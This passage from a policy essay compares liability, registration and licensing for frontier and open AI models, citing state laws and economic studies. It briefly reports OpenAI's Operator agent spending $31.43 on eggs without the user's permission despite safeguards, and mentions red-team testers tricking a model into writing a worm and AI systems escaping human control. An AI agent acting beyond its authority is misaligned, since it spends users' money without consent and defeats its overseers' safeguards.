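Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, suggests a middle position in *Responsibility follows control*. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the site runs on Drupal's code. But it is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws, because it controls that process. A developer of open models likewise controls what it trains on, what it tests and whether it publishes, so on this view it should answer for those choices. The position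 fits negligence better than strict liability, and it would leave the hospital without compensation if the developer had chosen carefully.

### Whom a national rule would reach

By 2026, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and OpenAI in the United States had all published capable open models. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would apply whenever a model injures a resident of the state that adopts them, wherever the developer is based. But a court must also have authority over the developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company there because it had not directed its business at the state. A Chinese company that only posts weights on a website could make the same argument.

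Even if the hospital won, it would still have to collect the money. A French developer with American customers probably has bank accounts or unpaid invoices in the United States that a court could seize. A Chinese developer without American business may have no assets there to seize, and a Chinese court might not enforce the judgment.

The ARCH Act's computing threshold could miss a foreign developer that trains its models efficiently. The companion bill also covers any company that controls a frontier model, however little computation the company used, so its definition would suit a state that wanted to cover capable open models from anywhere.

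A rule that in practice binds only American developers could lead criminals to use foreign models instead. Its safety benefit would then depend on how far the best American open models are ahead of foreign ones. A commentary published by LawAI gives a reason to restrain American releases regardless. It argues that the United States cannot sensibly spend public money on competing with China in AI while giving China open access to some of its most powerful systems.

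Legislators could also make domestic companies liable for harm caused by foreign models. Under the companion bill, businesses that host or deploy a defective model would share liability if their own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the injury. An American site that hosted the hobbyist's copy might have to pay, whereas the ARCH Act would exempt it. In the European Union, a company that builds a Chinese model into a medical device is liable for the device as its manufacturer. These rules give businesses a reason to check the models they use or distribute, but they don't prevent a criminal from downloading the weights from a foreign site and running them on a private computer.

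## Liability compared with registration and licensing

Liability makes a company pay after its model causes harm, provided the victims can identify the company, prove their case and collect the money. It does not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model, so in October 2023 the scientists proposed liability together with measures that apply before anyone is hurt. The main ones are registration and licensing. Registration requires a company to tell the government that a model exists and give key facts about it. Licensing forbids anyone to build or deploy a model without the government's permission.

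### Three tiers, and a statement without liability

Bengio and colleagues proposed stricter rules for more dangerous models: registration for frontier models, safety standards and liability for hazardous ones, and licensing for exceptionally capable future ones. The tiers are cumulative, so a licensed developer could still be liable. They also depend on one another, because a government must test a model to know that it belongs in a higher tier.

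A week later, six of the same scientists (Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hadfield, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang) were among the 19 people who signed the Ditchley statement, whose text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted mandatory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and modified versions. They also wanted independent audits, and red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. Developers would have to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross those lines, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. Russell said that if developers could not do that, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

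This amounts to licensing, though the signatories did not call it that, and they did not limit it to future models. But they did not mention liability. The international purpose of the meeting doesn't fully explain the omission, because the statement includes a paragraph of advice on domestic regulation. The signatories gave no reason, but they may have thought damages were irrelevant to the dangers they had in mind, which included terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape human control.

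Registering open copies would help only a little with a hobbyist who posts an altered model under a false name. The hobbyist would be breaking the law, but the police would still have to identify them. Websites that host models could refuse unregistered copies, which would at least make those copies harder to find. The shutdown rule is much harder to apply to open models, since nobody can switch off copies on private computers.

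### Who chooses the precaution

In the hospital example, the developer can buy two safeguards against the $10 billion worm, one worth its $50 million cost and one not worth its $150 million cost. If the law requires only registration, the government learns that the model exists and perhaps that it can write malicious code, but the developer may release it without either safeguard. Under negligence law, the developer chooses its safeguards, knowing that a court may later find the choice careless. Under licensing, an official decides which safeguards are necessary, and the developer must wait for approval.

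An official who knew all the figures would require the first safeguard but not the second. If the official thought the first safeguard cut the risk by only 0.4 percentage points instead of one, it would seem to prevent $40 million of expected harm for $50 million, and the official would wrongly let the developer leave it out. A more cautious official might require both safeguards, and the developer would then spend $150 million on the second to prevent $100 million of expected harm. Liability leaves these calculations to the developer, which has reason to spend too little on safeguards if it cannot pay for a disaster or expects nobody to sue.

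Of the three measures, only liability compensates victims. Fines go to the state, and registration benefits a victim only if it helps them win a lawsuit.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared the two approaches long before anyone applied them to AI. He identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much the system costs to run.

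Frontier developers know more about their models than any agency does, which seems to be a reason to prefer liability. If a company understands a risk better than the government does, it makes sense to let the company choose the precautions and pay for its mistakes. Weil relies heavily on this difference in knowledge. A developer that expected to pay for harm would probably take precautions that are obviously worth their cost even if no rule required them. Where the right precaution is less obvious, Weil expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax.

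Ramakrishnan accepts that the companies have most of the expertise, but draws the opposite conclusion, that the law has to order them to investigate the dangers. Society depends on them to discover those dangers, Ramakrishnan argues, and the fear of lawsuits discourages testing and disclosure.

Even honest companies may misjudge the risk in a way that liability does not correct. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose five companies each have a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and releasing such a model makes sense only if the chance is below 1%. The companies estimate the chance at 0.5%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. Their average is right, but the company with the lowest estimate releases its model because it sincerely expects to pay little in damages.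 A rule that required every company to take certain precautions would apply to that company too.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is far larger than a company could pay for. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, but a regulator can order it not to release a model regardless of how much money it has. Shavell (2008) makes this point about regulation generally in *Liability for Accidents*. But a regulator that can only impose fines has the same problem as a court, because a company cannot pay a fine that exceeds its assets.

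The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Shavell writes that liability makes good use of what victims know, so it has an advantage when they naturally see how they were hurt. A family that finds a chatbot's messages on a dead teenager's phone knows whom to suspect. A hospital attacked by a worm may never learn which model wrote it, and nobody can ordinarily sue over disinformation that swings an election.

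Weil concedes the point about elections and adds a case in which the chain of events is too long for liability to work. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures people. No court would plausibly make Meta pay, even though its decision contributed to the injuries. Weil thinks this may justify some direct regulation of open release.

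Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone has been hurt, while inspectors must check companies that may never hurt anyone. But Shavell cites estimates that the administrative costs of lawsuits, mostly for lawyers and the parties' time, come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Ordinary insurance would compensate people more cheaply, so he thinks the liability system must justify its cost largely by preventing accidents. There are also only a few frontier developers to inspect, so a regulator for them would cost little compared with a worm that causes $10 billion in damage.

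Together, the tests favour liability for harms like those in the chatbot suits and regulation for catastrophes, but the same model can cause both. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that society generally does best by using the two together. A regulator that cannot tell which models are riskiest can set a minimum standard for all of them. A developer that knows its own model is unusually dangerous then has a reason to do more, because under liability it may have to pay for the harm. The standard also restrains companies that expect to escape lawsuits or could not pay if they lost.

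### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Supporters of combining the tools disagree about which should come first. Four days after the scientists' revised paper appeared in *Science*, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in Lawfare that they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They saw tort law as a way to fill the gap until Congress or the states acted, and as a useful supplement afterwards. When the rules are out of date, a jury can still judge a new technique on the facts of the case. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency.

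Their case against relying on tort law is partly that it is slow. A claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle, so judges get few chances to say what the law requires of AI developers. The experts a court would consult also often have close ties to the companies.

Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the main measure, with others filling its gaps. Regulation is good at making companies adopt known safety practices, but a company that has followed every rule has no further reason to invent better practices, whereas a strictly liable company does. Legislatures could avoid the delay by passing liability rules before the first disaster.

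Weil would require insurance to deal with overconfident companies. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. The requirement would be close to a licence issued by an insurer, and it would work better than an official licence only if the insurer judged the risk better than an official could.

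The deepest disagreement is over how governments should respond when nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. Weil argues that no set of rules could ensure the safety of frontier AI, short of a worldwide ban above some level of capability, so developers should bear the risk. The scientists, who also thought that nobody knew how to make advanced autonomous systems safe, concluded that governments must be able to halt them. For the most dangerous models, the scientists have the better argument, because an official can refuse permission for a model without knowing how to make it safe. Weil's point is a much stronger objection to detailed safety rules than to a power to refuse permission.

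That power can also do damage. Weil blames the regulations that Congress strengthened in 1974 for almost entirely stifling nuclear energy in the United States, even though nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants. Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few people notice the benefits lost when they reject one.

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan, one of the authors Weil was replying to, argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and he described relying on liability alone as "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

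### Licences and large companies

Critics of licensing say it would protect the leading companies, which can afford the paperwork. When TIME put this to the scientists in October 2023, Bengio called it a "completely false argument", because only companies with the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He was more worried that companies would influence legislators to make the rules too weak. Russell called the charge "utter nonsense on stilts". He said sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants open every year.

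Bengio's answer works for a small company that trains a modest model, but not for one trying to catch up with the leaders. A newcomer would need the same licence as OpenAI but have much less money for tests and lawyers. Russell's comparison has a similar weakness, since a cafe's permits are fairly cheap and routine, unlike a licence that would depend on proving a frontier model safe. Compulsory insurance could also keep newcomers out, so the problem isn't unique to licensing.

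Before the Bletchley Park summit, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute supported a federal licensing system in an open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. The system would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, and developers of advanced systems would have to show that the benefits of those systems outweighed the risks. Many companies that have never trained a frontier model would be covered, and Bengio's answer would not hold for them. Like the Ditchley signatories, the two organisations did not mention liability.

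In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to a Senate subcommittee three months before the October paper, Bengio (2023) proposed that only licensed people and organisations should have access to the most capable models. To keep power from concentrating in a few corporations, he wanted to require a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest goals. He called for closer scrutiny than the drug, transport or nuclear industries face, and mentioned liability only in passing, as one incentive to take care.

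### Safety cases in court

The documents that companies write for regulators can also help decide lawsuits. The most useful would be the safety cases that the scientists proposed in *Science*. In the hospital example, the developer might claim that nobody without hacking skills could get the model to produce a working worm. The developer would support this with narrower claims, for example that the model refuses such requests and that monitoring catches people who try to trick it. Each narrower claim would need evidence, such as a record of how long outside testers tried to get a worm and how often they succeeded.

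If the testers succeeded in three of 100 attempts and the company released the model anyway, the hospital could use the record to show that the company foresaw the harm. If the safety case also described a safeguard that the company never installed, that could show the harm was preventable. These are the two parts of the scientists' October condition. The company could also use the safety case in its defence, to show that it had looked for the danger and that a regulator had accepted its reasoning.

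According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat violating a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. Obeying safety rules, like following industry custom, is not a complete defence unless the legislature makes it one.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) adds that courts cannot easily define reasonable care for AI agents while the industry lacks clear standards. If companies had to publish their safety methods, courts could compare developers' precautions. This could make a fault standard easier to apply, even if no official reviewed the documents.

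There is an economic argument for going further and making compliance a full defence. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, note that courts make mistakes, so even a careful company risks losing in court. This can discourage activities that benefit society more than they benefit the company. They argue that in such cases, compliance with safety standards should sometimes rule out tort liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

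This could happen in the version of the earlier release decision that includes benefits to others. Society gains $30 million from the release, and the developer earns $60 million before paying for any of the $100 million in expected harm. Suppose the developer has been careful but expects juries to find it negligent in two out of three such cases. Its expected payments are about $67 million, more than it would earn, so it keeps the model off the market. A compliance defence would make the release worthwhile for the developer again.

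The defence would do harm if the standard were poor. If the regulator had forgotten to require the first safeguard, the developer could skip it and owe the hospital nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that companies would stop improving their safety practices once they met the official requirements, which could leave those practices at an early, primitive stage.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

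Some legislators have proposed this kind of protection as a reward for openness. Haykel describes two proposals from 2025. One, Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, would protect developers from suits over errors their AI makes when licensed professionals use it. In return, developers would have to publish and update documentation that covers, among other things, training data, known failures and the measures against them. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose the protection.

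If a doctor relied on a covered system that recommended the wrong dose, the injured patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. This makes sense if the doctor could have spotted the mistake, but much less sense if no doctor could have. The act would not protect the developer in the hospital example, because the person who used the model to write the worm was a criminal, not a licensed professional.

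California's SB 813 would have a wider effect. The state's attorney general would authorise private organisations to certify developers that passed audits of their precautions against serious risks. A certified developer would have a defence in California suits over personal injury or property damage, including the hospital's. These organisations resemble the competing private regulators that Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic had proposed.

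Haykel sees several problems with this plan. The organisations would need paying customers, so they might compete by being lenient, and the attorney general may lack the expertise to notice. An audit could be out of date within weeks or months. Companies with the riskiest products might not apply, though they would then remain open to lawsuits.

To show how little a certificate might guarantee, he cites OpenAI's agent Operator, which in February 2025 spent $31.43 on eggs without a reporter's permission, even though OpenAI had built in safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. The loss was trivial, but a similar failure in a hospital or a bank would not be, and a certificate issued beforehand could leave the victims without a claim.

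Granting companies immunity in exchange for information about dangers is most attractive if fear of lawsuits is what keeps them from investigating and disclosing those dangers, as Ramakrishnan believes. But a legislature can also require companies to publish the information without limiting victims' claims, as California did later in 2025.

### What legislatures chose

California's SB 53 relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and developers need no licence to build or release a model. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the section on penalties, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue to collect them. A company can be fined for failing to publish or report, or for breaking its own framework. In October 2023 the scientists asked companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments stating what they would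 do if a model showed a particular dangerous capability. SB 53 gives such commitments legal force once a company puts them in its framework.

The fines are small for companies of this size. If the developer in the hospital example promised the $50 million safeguard and then left it out, a single fine would cost it at most a fiftieth of what it saved. The hospital could not sue under SB 53, but it could use the broken promise as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit. The threat of damages would give the developer a much stronger reason to keep its promise than the fine does.

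SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition is narrower than the scientists' proposal on false safety claims because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 gives only whistleblowers a private right to sue. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes it as a right for employees who suffer retaliation. They can obtain court orders and legal fees but not damages, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Their reports may still help other people's lawsuits by revealing a danger.

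Victims will not see everything that companies send to the state, because *California SB 53* (2025) exempts incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from public records requests. This makes it harder for the hospital to discover that it has a claim, although once it has sued, it could still ask the court to order the developer to produce its own copies. The law's findings also acknowledge that smaller developers, or ones behind the frontier, might someday pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

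New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to the scientists' first tier. The state has opened registration for large frontier developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the scientists wanted developers to register each *model*, and the state cannot learn from a list of companies alone that one of them has just trained a dangerous one.

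Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Even if the state never acted on an audit report, a developer that ignored an auditor's warning would find it hard to claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable, and a jury might consider the developer reckless enough to justify punitive damages.

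In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ditchley signatories had instead wanted developers to have to satisfy regulators before release. Under Anthropic's bill, a developer could sell a model that nobody understood well enough to call safe or dangerous.

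Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main proposal already before Congress. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the new wording is broad enough, it could eliminate the hospital's claim, which rests on state law, as well as the state's disclosure rules.

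## Whether liability makes companies safer: the evidence

Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* that liability, together with other measures, can prevent harm and encourage companies to invest in safety. They cited no evidence for this. Economists have tested parts of the claim in other industries, with mixed results, and a few have built mathematical models of AI companies. The lawsuits against chatbot makers also offer some direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret.

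### Product lawsuits and new products

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research. They estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15% at the average level of liability costs, but reduced research at very high levels. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production methods, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over defective designs.

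More research doesn't necessarily make products safer, and research may raise liability costs rather than the reverse. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, but it could also mean that inventive companies attract more lawsuits. He concedes that causality is hard to establish. Frontier developers already spend heavily on research, so the important figure is how much of that spending goes into safety, which the 1993 study did not measure.

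Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, came closer to measuring safety. They followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020, matching large groups of lawsuits with the companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices. While a company was being sued over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The drop was about half as large for rivals selling the same type. The litigation lasted seven years on average, and applications recovered about two years after it ended. The companies' applications for other types of device did not fall, and neither did their patent filings.

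To check that lawsuits caused the slowdown, Galasso and Luo compared companies whose device problems were public with companies whose problems were hidden under an FDA policy. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let some manufacturers report problems to a database that it did not publish. The database received 5.8 million reports, and few people outside the agency knew it existed. Only public reports made lawsuits more likely, so companies whose problems happened to stay hidden faced fewer suits for reasons unrelated to their plans for new products. The comparison confirmed that lawsuits reduced new applications.

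Hidden reports may have as little effect in AI. If so, the incident reports that California keeps confidential under SB 53 will lead to few claims, and the threat of liability will be weaker than if the state published them.

Devices that companies introduced during the litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of all reported problems. The companies were more likely to file patents that mentioned safety or product failures during the suits, but not after they ended. However, Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so fewer injuries could partly mean fewer users. The companies may also have been responding to bad publicity. In a study of 29 product liability suits, Viscusi and Joni Hersch found that newspaper reports of pending cases were enough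 to lower a company's share price.

Device makers seemed to hold back redesigned products until litigation ended, partly because they feared a plaintiff might use the redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. An AI developer with the same fear might leave a known flaw in its model for years.

Liability can also drive out a supplier whose product others need. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied American companies that sold polymers to makers of medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued its supplier DuPont, and large suppliers withdrew from the market because the liability was out of proportion to their profits there. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change. A frontier developer that earned small fees from hospitals but could owe billions over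 medical errors might stop selling to them.

Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd which suggests that less liability can save lives. American states that limited damages and product liability claims had fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor accidents, than states that did not. The difference came to about 24,000 deaths between 1981 and 2000. One possible reason is that lower liability costs made safety equipment and medical care cheaper. But the states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected safety.

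### Doctors and drivers

There are many more studies of medical malpractice. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019, most of them about hospitals. The studies used measures such as insurance premiums, past claims and state limits on damages to gauge the threat of liability, and checked whether patients did better where the threat was greater. Some covered more than one outcome.

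| Outcome | Studies finding no association | Studies finding limited or partial evidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, warned that their method may have made an effect harder to find. The researchers had combined studies of subtle legal changes with studies of claims and premiums, and doctors often don't know their state's law or whether it has changed.

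Studies of limits on damages disagree. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in hospital care after states capped damages for pain and suffering, but it did find signs that care improved when states changed the legal standard to expect better treatment. This gives some support to the scientists' interest in what the law requires of developers, as distinct from how much they pay. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states introduced caps. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors review one another's work, lists the states as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, and describes the evidence on motor accidents as mixed after nearly a dozen studies.

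The malpractice results are the best reason to doubt that liability automatically makes people careful, but they apply only partly to frontier AI. A frontier developer has lawyers who know the law, and it would probably pay most of a large judgment itself, whereas insurance pays for most doctors. Most of these studies also compare somewhat more liability with somewhat less, so they cannot show what would happen if doctors faced none. An AI developer whose victims cannot prove their case is closer to that position.

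### Polluters that cannot pay

The studies most relevant to catastrophes concern companies that can avoid paying for the damage they do. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) examined a 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiaries' pollution. Some regional appeals courts had already protected parents in this way, so the ruling changed the law only in the other regions. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the law changed with plants in regions where it didn't, before and after the ruling.

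Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where their parent companies gained protection from liability. The plants invested less in pollution control but did not produce more. The increase came from the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. This suggests that an AI company could weaken a liability law by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets.

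Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened after Texas began in 2001 to require oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Insurers set premiums partly on a driller's safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Small drillers produced less, and their environmental performance improved substantially. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production that small drillers gave up.

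This is the best evidence for compulsory insurance, but insurers had long experience with oil wells, and the damage from one well is small enough to insure. The law worked partly by moving business from small companies to large ones. Even the largest AI companies could not pay for a catastrophe, so shifting business to them would not solve the problem.

### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it mostly helped companies limit their liability and did little to reduce the number of attacks. Insurers had poor data because the law did not require companies to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data. The data they did have went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 an unexpected wave of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) led insurers to double or triple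 many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption, and competition discouraged them from asking for more intrusive checks. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff used the information. This left insurers with less evidence of which safeguards worked.

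Most of these problems also apply to AI. For example, when a victim cannot tell that a model was involved, insurers won't record the case as an AI incident. Insurers had thousands of cyber customers, and a questionnaire was the cheapest way to assess them. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an insurer could afford to send engineers to each one.

Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is also mainly about insurance, so it is less relevant to a developer that has little cover and would have to pay damages itself. They prefer the reporting rules in SB 53, because governments and insurers could eventually learn from the reports which precautions work.

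### What the formal models assume

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models how profit-seeking AI developers would act under different rules when their algorithms might harm people outside the company and nobody knows in advance how great the harm will be. In the model, neither government approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. When testing was cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best possible result, even if developers could lose only what they owned.

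An example with invented figures shows why the combination can work. A developer worth $5 billion can earn $2 billion by releasing a model, and nobody else benefits from the release. There is a 10% chance that the model will do $40 billion of damage, and otherwise it is harmless. The expected harm is $4 billion, which is more than the profit, so releasing the model untested is a bad idea. But the developer can pay at most $7 billion, its original worth plus the profit. It therefore expects to pay $700 million in damages, which is less than the profit, and releases the model.

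Now suppose the law requires a cheap test that shows for certain whether the model is harmful. If the model is harmful, the developer would lose everything by releasing it, so the developer keeps it off the market. If the model is harmless, the developer releases it and earns the $2 billion. Without liability, the test would not help, because the developer could profit from a model it knew was harmful.

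The outcome depends on how much the test reveals. If a worrying result meant only a 20% chance of disaster, the developer would expect to pay $1.4 billion, which is still less than its profit, so it would release the model even though the expected harm was $8 billion. Current tests of frontier models are usually inconclusive in this way.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a different policy in the May 2026 version of their paper. They now assume that developers disagree about the risks and that the regulator cannot see what each developer believes. Under these assumptions, a tax on expected harm does not produce the best result. Liability has a similar weakness, because a developer that is sure its model is harmless expects to pay nothing. They propose a system much closer to licensing than to liability, in which the regulator would decide whether to allow immediate release or only a limited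 trial and, after a trial, whether to allow public release.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how thoroughly businesses check the work of the AI agents they deploy. A business that bears only part of the harm its agents do checks too little, and as its share approaches zero, so does the amount of checking. For example, if a business pays for a quarter of the harm and an hour of checking costs $100, it will stop when another hour would prevent less than $400 of harm. Society would be better off if it continued until another hour would prevent less than $100 of harm.

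This states the externality argument precisely but is not independent evidence for it. The model assumes that businesses know how much harm checking prevents and calculate how to respond to costs. The malpractice studies give some reason to doubt that people always make such calculations.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, looks at how a company that provides a model and the businesses that build on it divide the work of making it safe. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. The cost of such accidents, for each unit the agency sells, is

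b / n^β

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the size of the cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If β is ½, halving the cost takes four times as much data.

The agencies bear this cost in the basic model. They tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot helps each of them take business from the others. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work makes all the agencies more profitable but it recovers only part of that gain through the fees it negotiates with them. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

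Making the provider liable instead of the agencies changes little, since the provider can charge higher fees to cover the cost. If this is right, AI Now's complaint that developers use contracts to pass responsibility to small customers matters less for safety than it seems to. But this conclusion holds only if the customers understand the risk well enough to bargain over it. The model also counts only losses that a company bears, such as penalties and damage to its reputation, so it leaves out injuries to strangers who never find out which AI model caused them. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks.

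### Chatbot makers after the lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products soon after families sued them. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and the company announced new protections the same week, including changes to its models for users under 18 and a reminder after an hour of use. In December 2024, days after two families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November.

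Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. That day, OpenAI described plans to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis and to introduce parental controls. The controls, which it launched on 29 September, let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress.

These companies acted before the litigation ended, whereas the device makers seemed to wait. Software is easier to change than an artificial hip, and delay would have looked terrible when the alleged victims were children.

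The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but the companies faced other pressures at the same time. OpenAI had said on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raine suit, that it was working to detect distress better. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

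Neither Garcia nor the Raines sued Meta, but in late August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that the company's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Publicity alone may therefore have been enough to bring about changes like OpenAI's. But Meta could also have acted to avoid being sued, having seen it happen to other companies. Comparing companies before and after they are sued misses this deterrence, and so can make liability look less effective than it is.

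It is also unclear how much safer users became. A teenager can open an account without telling a parent, and a company can announce a safeguard that often fails. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often the chatbots gave dangerous replies before and after each change, and only the companies have those records.

### Disasters too rare to count

Almost all of this evidence concerns harms that happen often and that someone can pay for, such as faulty implants, birth injuries and bad advice from chatbots. The scientists' call was mainly about rare, extreme harms. If each of five frontier developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, one would happen every 200 years on average. A liability law that halved the risk would reduce that to one every 400 years, but nobody could tell by counting catastrophes whether the law had worked.

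Researchers could measure precautions instead, as Akey and Appel did with investment in pollution control. They might compare how much developers spend on safety, or how long they test a model before release, in places with different liability laws. But frontier developers sell the same models almost everywhere, so a strict law in one state could change their behaviour in all the others and leave researchers no unaffected state to compare it with.

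Companies would also have to take the right precautions. Parental controls may prevent some suicides, but they don't stop a criminal from using a model to write a worm. The Texas drillers and the subsidiaries in the *Bestfoods* study most resemble a developer facing liability for a catastrophe, because they could avoid paying for some of the harm they caused, and they were less careful when they could avoid it.
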